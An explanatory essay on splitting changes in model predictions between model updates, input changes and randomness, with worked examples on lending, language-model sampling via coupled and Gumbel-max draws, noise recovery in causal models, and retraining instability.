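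Because of the loop, applicants who follow a lender's advice may still be refused. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) studies applicants who do what an explanation recommends and then face a model that the lender has updated in response to such actions. Standard explanations, which look for any change that would reverse the decision, can fail this way. Advice that improves the applicant's actual qualifications holds up under a broad range of conditions, so the paper recommends that lenders give only that kind. If enough borrowers paid off their debts just to raise their scores under the current model, the lender might find that having no debts no longer predicted repayment as well, and lower the penalty per debt in the next model.

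A single borrower among millions has almost no influence on a credit model, so we can ignore this effect when explaining one score. The effect matters when a model learns from one person. *Heirloom* (2026) studies phones that keep a small add-on to a language model, called an adapter, for each user. The system trains the adapter on the user's history and keeps it when the phone maker replaces the underlying model. The user's new data can then change a prediction both as input and by training the adapter.

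To separate the two, the company needs a third model, which it trains like the new one but without the user's new data. Suppose an app predicts how many stars a user will give a film:

| | Old history | New history |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| **New model, trained without the user's new ratings** | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| **New model, as released** | 3.4 | 4.0 |

The prediction rose from 3.0 to 4.0 stars, and the symmetric split attributes 0.6 of the rise to the new model and 0.4 to the new history. But without the user's new ratings, the prediction would have been 3.1, so those ratings caused 0.9 of the rise, 0.2 as input and 0.7 through their effect on the model's training.

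This case is like that of the borrower who repaid debts because of the update, except that the company can train the model again without one user's data, whereas it can't rerun a borrower's year without the update. Training involves some randomness, so the company should train both versions several times before giving much weight to a difference of a tenth of a star.

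## Random outputs and models estimated from data

The models so far return exactly one output for each input. Most credit models do this, but language models usually generate text partly at random. Researchers can't use a computer to run the processes that set people's wages, so they have to estimate those processes from data. In both cases, part of a change may be due to neither the model nor the input.

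Suppose a lender has a language model read each borrower's file and answer "approve" or "refuse". For one borrower, the chances of approval are:

| | Old file | New file |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | 60% | 63% |
| **New model** | 64% | 70% |

The answer was "refuse" last year and "approve" this year. But two runs of the old model on the old file give different answers 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), while a run of the old model on the old file and a run of the new model on the new file differ 46% of the time. The answer is slightly less likely to change when both the model and the file change than when neither does, so a single reversal is no evidence that either change mattered.

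Before dividing any change, the lender should rerun the old model on the old file several times to see how much the output varies on its own. This variation can be large. When Liu and Han reran coding agents without changing anything, the outcome changed on as many of the hardest tasks as when they swapped the harness.

### Greedy decoding does not remove all the variation

Setting the temperature to zero, which means always picking the most probable word, removes the random choice, but the answers can still vary. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the same prompt can produce different words depending on whether the server processes it alone or in a batch with other requests. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the last digits of a sum, and fast software chooses that order partly by the size of the batch. If two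 words are almost equally probable, this difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word.

Other customers' requests can change the answer a borrower gets, much as Ben's laboratory result changed Anna's place on the doctor's list. A fixed random seed doesn't prevent this, because it controls only the random choice of words. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), the server also needs software that gives the same result whatever else is in the batch.

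Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the effect on the probabilities themselves. They ran four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on several kinds of chip and varied the other questions in the batch. In all four models, probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 moved much less. One run may therefore be enough to find the fragile points in an answer, where more than one word had a substantial probability.

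The lender should also do the baseline runs at the same time as the others, because a rerun of the "old model" six months later might use a different model. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that cloud providers may replace a model without changing its name. OpenAI returns a "system fingerprint" with each answer to help customers notice such changes.

### Averaging over runs, with or without the same luck

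The usual solution is to replace each random output with its average. An average is a single number, so everything in the earlier sections applies. The borrower's chance of approval rose by 10 percentage points, and the symmetric split attributes 5.5 points to the model and 4.5 to the file. This split explains the change in the chance of approval, but not why this borrower was refused and then approved.

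Averages can also take a lot of runs. With 100 runs for each of the four combinations, the model's share has a standard error of about 4.8 points, nearly as large as the share itself. Reducing it to 1 point takes about 2,300 runs per combination. (For a one-word answer, the lender can simply read the probabilities from the model, but this rarely works for longer answers.)

The lender can get the same precision with far fewer draws, about 300, by using the same random number for all four combinations. The program draws a number u between 0 and 1, and each combination produces an approval if u is below its chance of approval. If u is 0.50, all four produce approvals, and if u is 0.80, all four produce refusals. Only draws between 0.60 and 0.70 lead to different decisions, so most of the randomness cancels out when we subtract.

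Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) prove in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* that sharing random draws between two models, which they call coupling, leaves the expected difference in scores unchanged. The variance of the difference falls by twice the covariance of the scores, so coupling helps when the models tend to succeed on the same draws. On college computer science questions, coupling reduced the number of samples needed to compare two Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, by 40% for the same precision. The reduction reached 75% for very similar models and disappeared for very different ones. An old model and its update will often be similar, so coupling suits this problem.

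Coupling does change how often one model approves while the other refuses. On the old file, the new model approves 64% of the time and the old model 60%. With separate draws, only the new model approves in 25.6% of comparisons, and only the old model approves in 21.6%. With shared draws, these rates are 4% and 0%. The difference is 4 points in both cases, but the claim that the update would have turned some approvals into refusals is true only with separate draws.

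Using shared random draws instead of separate ones can reverse a ranking of models. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with two prompts and three models, whose chances of a good answer are 40%, 48% and 50% on one prompt and 100%, 90% and 89% on the other. When the models are ranked by how often they beat each other, the first model comes last with separate draws and first with shared ones. In an experiment with 500 real questions and another language model as the judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model tied for first place with a compressed copy of itself when the draws were separate, but was ahead of the copy when they were shared.

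### Treating the random draw as a third cause

If the lender stored its random draws, it can explain the borrower's single reversal as well. Say u was 0.65 last year and 0.30 this year. With last year's draw, only the new model on the new file approves. With this year's draw, all four combinations approve. Averaging over the six orders in which the model, the file and the draw can change gives:

- draw: 2/3
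- model: 1/6
- file: 1/6

The borrower's result changed mostly because of luck. If u had been 0.65 in both years, luck would have played no part in the change, and 1/2 would be attributed to the model and 1/2 to the file. The averages would still be 5.5 and 4.5 points.

### Reusing a language model's luck, step by step

A real language model picks from a vocabulary of many thousands of words and word fragments, so a single cutoff is not enough. A common method is the *Gumbel-max trick*, named after the statistician Emil Gumbel:

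1. The model computes a score for each word, such as the logarithm of its probability.
2. The program draws a separate random number for each word, using the formula −ln(−ln u) with a fresh u between 0 and 1.
3. It adds each word's random number to its score and picks the word with the highest total.

This selects each word with exactly the probability the model assigned to it. To couple two models, the program keeps the random numbers and replaces only the scores.

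For example, the lender might add a third answer, "refer", which sends the file to a human. The old model gives a probability of 50% to "approve", 30% to "refer" and 20% to "refuse". An update changes these to 30%, 50% and 20%.

| | Random number | Total, old model | Total, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Approve** | 0.4 | −0.69 + 0.4 = −0.29 | −1.20 + 0.4 = −0.80 |
| **Refer** | 0.7 | −1.20 + 0.7 = −0.50 | −0.69 + 0.7 = 0.01 |
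| **Refuse** | −0.3 | −1.61 − 0.3 = −1.91 | −1.61 − 0.3 = −1.91 |

With these random numbers, the old model approves and the new one refers. For a longer answer, the program repeats the procedure at each position in the text.

Usually nobody has stored the random numbers. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) shows how to infer them from a finished text. At each position, the word that appears must have had the highest total of model score plus random number. The program draws a value for that total, draws lower totals for all the other words, and subtracts the model's scores to get the random numbers. Many sets of random numbers could have produced the same text, so each run gives one plausible set, and repeated runs give a range of possible counterfactual texts.

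This method can also show what else changes when someone edits a model. One edit changed the location a model gives for the Louvre from Paris to Rome. When the edited model regenerated 75 sentences that had placed the museum in Paris, using the same random draws, it placed the museum in Rome 54.6% of the time. Other details often changed too. Even on unrelated sentences from Wikipedia, the edited model's version differed from the original by 10–15%, although the edit used the most precise of the editing techniques tested.

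*Gumbel Machine* (2026) replays recovered random numbers after a change of input rather than a change of model. It changes the score that the prompt asks for and reuses the random numbers recovered from a piece of student writing, so that the new version stays close to the original. An analyst can combine the two methods by replaying one text's random numbers through all four combinations of old and new model and prompt.

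The method needs both models' probabilities for every word, which companies may not share, and the models must use the same vocabulary. Each random number is also tied to a position in the text. If the new model inserts one extra word near the beginning, every later random number applies to a different point in the sentence, and the two texts can diverge for reasons that have little to do with the update.

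### Different couplings give different counterfactuals

The Gumbel-max trick is one way to turn random numbers into answers. Another is to divide the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one per answer, each as long as that answer's probability, and pick the answer whose segment contains a uniform random number u. This also reproduces the model's probabilities exactly, whatever order the segments are in. With either method, we can take a case the old model approved and ask what the new model would have answered with the same random numbers.

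| Method | Approve | Refer | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Line in the order approve, refer, refuse** | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| **Line in the order approve, refuse, refer** | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| **Gumbel-max** | 60% | 33% | 7% |
| **Separate draws** | 30% | 50% | 20% |

No experiment could show which row is right, because the old model's answers have the same probabilities in every row, and so do the new model's. The rows differ only in how they pair old answers with new ones, and nobody sees these pairs in ordinary use. Yet a lender using the second row would tell an approved applicant that the update might well have led to a refusal, while a lender using the first would say that it could not have.

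The best-known condition proposed for narrowing the choice is *counterfactual stability*, which allows an answer to change only to one whose probability has risen relative to that of the original answer. The Gumbel-max trick always satisfies this condition, but the first two rows also satisfy it in the lender's case, so the condition doesn't settle that case. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the Gumbel-max trick is the only option if the process adds independent random numbers from one distribution to the scores and picks the highest total. They defend this assumption by citing its long use in research on human choice, which is a reason of convenience.

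Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, suggest choosing the coupling that works best for a stated purpose, such as estimating an average effect with few samples. They also show that the Gumbel-max trick doesn't keep answers the same as often as possible. In the example, the old and new answers match 77% of the time with the trick, compared with 80% in the first line of the table. They prove that once there are three possible answers, no method based on shared random numbers can reach the highest possible match rate for every pair of models.

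For software, one can look up which method the program uses, and a developer tracing a fault can rerun the program with the same seed. A borrower has no reason to care about that method, so an explanation for the borrower should rely on the average shares, which are the same under every coupling.

### Real outcomes and their noise terms

To explain a change in a real outcome, such as a worker's pay, we need a model of the process that produced it, including influences that nobody measured. Budhathoki and colleagues describe such a method in an appendix. It makes three assumptions:

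- The analyst knows the causal graph, meaning which variables affect which.
- The analyst knows the function that produces each variable from its direct causes and a *noise term*, which stands for everything unobserved.
- Each function is invertible, so the observed values are compatible with only one value of each noise term.

Suppose a factory's orders affect a worker's weekly hours, and the hours affect weekly pay. Hours are 2 × orders plus noise, and pay is $20 × hours plus noise. Subtracting what the formulas predict from what happened gives the noise terms:

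| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| **Orders** | 15 | 15 |
| **Hours** | 30 | 40 |
| **Pay** | $650 | $780 |
| **Noise in hours** | 0 | 10 |
| **Noise in pay** | $50 | −$20 |

The analyst then replaces the first year's noise terms with the second year's, one at a time, and averages the effect of each replacement over all possible sequences. Orders didn't change, so their share is zero. The extra 10 hours add $200, and the noise in pay subtracts $70, perhaps because the worker lost a bonus. If orders had risen from 15 to 20 instead, that rise would explain all the extra hours and the $200 would be attributed to orders, which is why the paper uses the term *root* causes.

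Each variable gets only one share, even if both its formula and its noise changed. Suppose the employer raised the hourly rate to $22 in the second year. The noise in pay is then −$100 instead of −$20, and the share for pay is −$80. This share combines a gain of $70 from the higher rate and a loss of $150 from the noise, so a worker who saw only the −$80 would not know the rate had gone up.

The appendix applies an idea from the earlier paper *Why did the distribution change?* to individuals. That paper's method works with whole distributions, so it doesn't have to recover anyone's noise terms. This makes it easier to use, but it explains only differences between populations, such as the difference between men's and women's incomes.

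*The Counterfactual-Shapley Value* presents a method for explaining single changes in a large computer system. The method breaks the system into parts whose behavior is stable enough to predict from past data, estimates what each part would have done with different inputs, and applies the Shapley value to the results. The researchers used it to explain changes in the number of advertisements available for each search in a system that matches advertisements to searches. One cause they found was an outside event called "Cheetah Day".

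Invertibility often fails. Let x be whether a borrower received financial advice and y whether they repaid, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Four kinds of borrower are possible: those who always repay, those who never do, those who repay only with advice, and those who repay only without it. Someone who got advice and repaid could belong to the first kind, who would have repaid without advice, or the third, who would not have. We can't tell which from the data on this person.

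Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, treat the noise as unobserved and average over all the values that fit the observations. Averaging is more honest when the noise can't be recovered, but the result then describes people who look like this borrower in the data. The method also compares a person with others drawn from the population, whereas the borrower wants a comparison with their own situation last year.

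### When recovered noise misleads

Even if each function is invertible, recovering the noise requires an accurate estimate of the function. The estimate tends to be worst in unusual cases, which are the ones people most want explained. *Robust Root Cause Diagnosis using In-Distribution Interventions* (Nagalapatti, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in cloud computing, where engineers want to know which component caused a failure.

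Say a server normally handles between 0 and 10 requests at once, and its delay is 2 milliseconds per request plus a little noise. An engineer fits a straight line to this normal data. But the delay never goes much above 30 milliseconds, because the server starts turning requests away. One day it receives 50 requests and the delay is 31 milliseconds, so the true noise is 1. The fitted line predicts 100, so the recovered noise is 31 − 100 = −69. If the engineer asks what the delay would have been with 5 requests, the calculation gives 10 − 69 = −59 milliseconds, which is impossible, instead of the correct 10 + 1 = 11.

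Nagalapatti and colleagues propose drawing the noise at random from its normal range instead of recovering it. If the noise is usually between −1 and 1, the answer is between 9 and 11. This method doesn't use the fitted line's prediction for 50 requests. For a simple chain of causes with additive noise, they prove that the error from recovered noise grows with the distance between normal and abnormal conditions, while the error from random noise depends mainly on how variable the noise is.

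Drawing the noise at random is better when the noise is small and the case is far from the data. Recovering it can be better when the noise is large and the estimated function is reliable. The experiments include cases of both kinds. The noise in a person's pay is usually large because it includes talent, contacts and luck, so replacing it with a random draw would remove much of what is specific to that person.

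### Testing the split on estimated models

If researchers estimate the old and new functions from data, errors in the estimates carry over into the shares. Budhathoki and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 100 pairs of true models, which had one to five inputs and random coefficients between −5 and 5. Some were linear, and others were polynomials of degree two to four with interactions. They generated 2,000 cases from each model, fitted linear regression and XGBoost (a method based on decision trees), and compared the resulting shares with the true ones.

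Both kinds of fit gave shares close to the truth when the true models were linear, but the errors were larger and varied much more when the true models were polynomials. Part of that gap may reflect scale, because the paper reports absolute errors and polynomials produce much more widely spread outputs. For example, if an input is drawn from a standard normal distribution, its fourth power has a standard deviation of about 10, compared with 1 for the input itself.

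The test was also easier than most real problems. The outputs came directly from the true models, apparently without added noise. The inputs were independent of one another and had the same distribution before and after, so the fitted models rarely had to predict far outside their data. Real inputs are correlated and drift over time. The simulations support using the method with linear relationships and plenty of data, but they give little indication of how large the errors would be elsewhere.

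### A closer look at the earnings study

The same paper's study of 595 people, from the first section, attributes about 76% of the growth in their earnings between 1976 and 1982 to the mechanism. Several details affect how informative that figure is.

Earnings are in natural logarithms, and the paper calculates percentage growth from the logarithms themselves. The featured person's value rose from 6.2 to 8.3, which the paper describes as growth of roughly 34%. In dollars, earnings rose from about $490 to $4,020, or more than eightfold. (The paper labels the variable as earnings in the past year, but $490 for 40 weeks of work suggests a shorter period.) The average growth of 9% is similarly misleading. If the average logarithm in 1976 was around 6.4, a 9% increase is 0.58, so typical earnings rose by nearly 80%.

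The paper doesn't mention adjusting for inflation, and American consumer prices rose by about 70% over those six years. If the earnings are in current dollars, inflation alone would add about 0.53 to the logarithm of everyone's earnings. None of the inputs measures prices, so this increase would be attributed to the mechanism. It would exceed the mechanism's entire share of 0.44 (76% of 0.58). After inflation, pay for people with the same characteristics would have fallen, and the mechanism's large share would mostly reflect the declining value of the dollar.

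Budhathoki and colleagues instead support the 76% by citing the lower premium for white-collar work. But a lower premium reduces predicted earnings, so it can't help explain why the mechanism raised them.

The fits look suspicious. The paper reports an R-squared of roughly 0.99 for both years and cites this as evidence that linear models suit the data. R-squared normally measures the share of variation between people that a model explains. If log earnings had a standard deviation of 0.45, a true R-squared of 0.99 would mean that the model typically predicted a person's earnings to within about 5%, using only eight inputs such as education, experience and region, and nobody can predict wages that well.

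A likely explanation is that the regressions had no intercept, the constant that sets the starting level. The paper's formula for linear models has none. Without an intercept, common statistical software measures R-squared from zero instead of from the average. On that scale, predicting 6.4 for every person would score about 0.995, although it explains none of the differences between people.

A missing intercept would also distort the shares, because the other coefficients would have to make up for it. The coefficient for weeks worked could easily do so, since people worked most weeks of the year. If it had to supply 4 of the 6.4 at 47 weeks, it would be about 0.085 per week, and going from 40 weeks to 50 would add 0.85 to the logarithm. At the same weekly pay, those ten weeks should add only ln(50/40), or 0.22. The method attributed the featured person's rise mainly to weeks worked and experience,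 and a large share for weeks is what one would expect from such an error. A repeat of the study should include an intercept and count its change as part of the mechanism.

### The part that neither share explains

The shares also add up to the change in the *predicted* logarithm, not to the observed change. The observed change is the sum of three parts:

observed change = model share + input share + change in the residual,

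where the residual is the difference between a person's actual and predicted earnings. For a credit score, the last part is zero, because the program's output is the thing to be explained. For earnings, it can be the largest part.

By a rough calculation, a good model could predict about half of the featured person's rise of 2.1. The ten extra weeks add 0.22. If each year of experience raises pay by a generous 5%, six more years add 0.29. Inflation adds 0.53, bringing the total to 1.04. The rest is unexplained, but perhaps the person finished training, changed employers or had an unusually bad year in 1976.

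We should also expect a large residual because this person was chosen for having the biggest increase of all 595. Suppose the models' errors had a standard deviation of 0.35 and were unrelated in the two years. The change in error would have a standard deviation of about 0.5, and the largest of 595 such changes would be around 1.5. Adding the average rise of 0.58 gives an increase of about 2.1 for someone whose predicted growth was ordinary.

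Residuals largely cancel out when summed over many people, so this problem affects the aggregate figures less. For one person, the results should list the residual separately. The appendix's method does this automatically because it counts the noise in earnings as a cause.

### How far retraining moves a prediction

Machine-learning models add another source of chance, because training often involves random choices. A neural network starts from random weights and is trained on the cases in random order. Two runs on the same data can therefore produce models that are equally accurate overall but give different predictions for some individuals.

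Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, measured this disagreement on simulated patients and on real data about deaths within 30 days of a heart attack. They trained each kind of model 100 times and compared its predictions for the same 10,000 people. In one set of runs they drew new training data each time, and in another they changed only the random seed.

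The study used two measures of how much a patient's prediction varied across the 100 models. The first is the width of the range that contains the middle 95% of the patient's 100 predictions. The second is the *flip rate*, the share of model pairs that disagree about whether the patient is above a treatment threshold. If 80 models put a patient above the threshold and 20 put them below, 1,600 of the 4,950 pairs disagree, so the flip rate is about 32%.

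For neural networks, changing only the seed moved individual predictions about as much as drawing a new training set. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, was far more stable, and with a standard solver it gives essentially the same model each time on the same data. This difference did not show up in overall accuracy, which was between 74.0% and 74.1% for every kind of model in the simulation with 5,000 training cases. Siddappa and colleagues cite similar earlier findings, including one that repeated retraining changes predictions more for some social groups than others.

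The borrower's split is still certain, because the company released two particular programs and the new one gives 640 on the old file. Retraining matters when we want to explain why the new program differs, for example because of better data. Suppose a patient's predicted risk rises from 12% to 18% after an update while their record stays the same, so the model's share is 6 points. The hospital then trains each version 100 times with different seeds, and this patient's average risk is 12.5% under the old version and 14.5% under the new one. The update itself therefore adds 2 points on average. The other 4 points come from chance in the two original training runs, and a different seed might have removed them.

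A single retrained control, like the one in the emergency department study, takes less computation. Siddappa and colleagues also replaced the laboratory results with random numbers, as a placebo. Untested patients then kept their places on the alert list, which is good evidence that the information in the real results had caused them to lose those places.

### Putting intervals around the shares

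For models estimated from data, Budhathoki and colleagues suggest bootstrap confidence intervals. The analyst draws a random sample from the original data, fits the old and new models to it, and computes the shares. After repeating this perhaps 1,000 times, the analyst reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. In the earnings study, each draw should select people and keep both survey years for each person, because somebody who earned more than predicted in 1976 probably did so again in 1982. If training is random, each repetition also needs a new seed, or the interval will leave out the uncertainty due to randomness in training.

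Before trusting such an interval, an analyst can split one year's data at random into two halves and treat them as "old" and "new". The mechanism is the same in both halves, so its true share is zero. If the estimated share for a typical person is still 0.2 in either direction, a share of 0.15 in the real comparison is weak evidence that the mechanism changed.

An interval covers only errors that vary from sample to sample. If all 1,000 regressions lack an intercept, the interval can be narrow and wrong. The interval also does not cover the choice of order. If the borrower's two models were estimates, an analyst might find that the model's share in the symmetric split is 55 points, give or take 5. The two orders would still give about 40 and 70, and more data would not bring them closer together.
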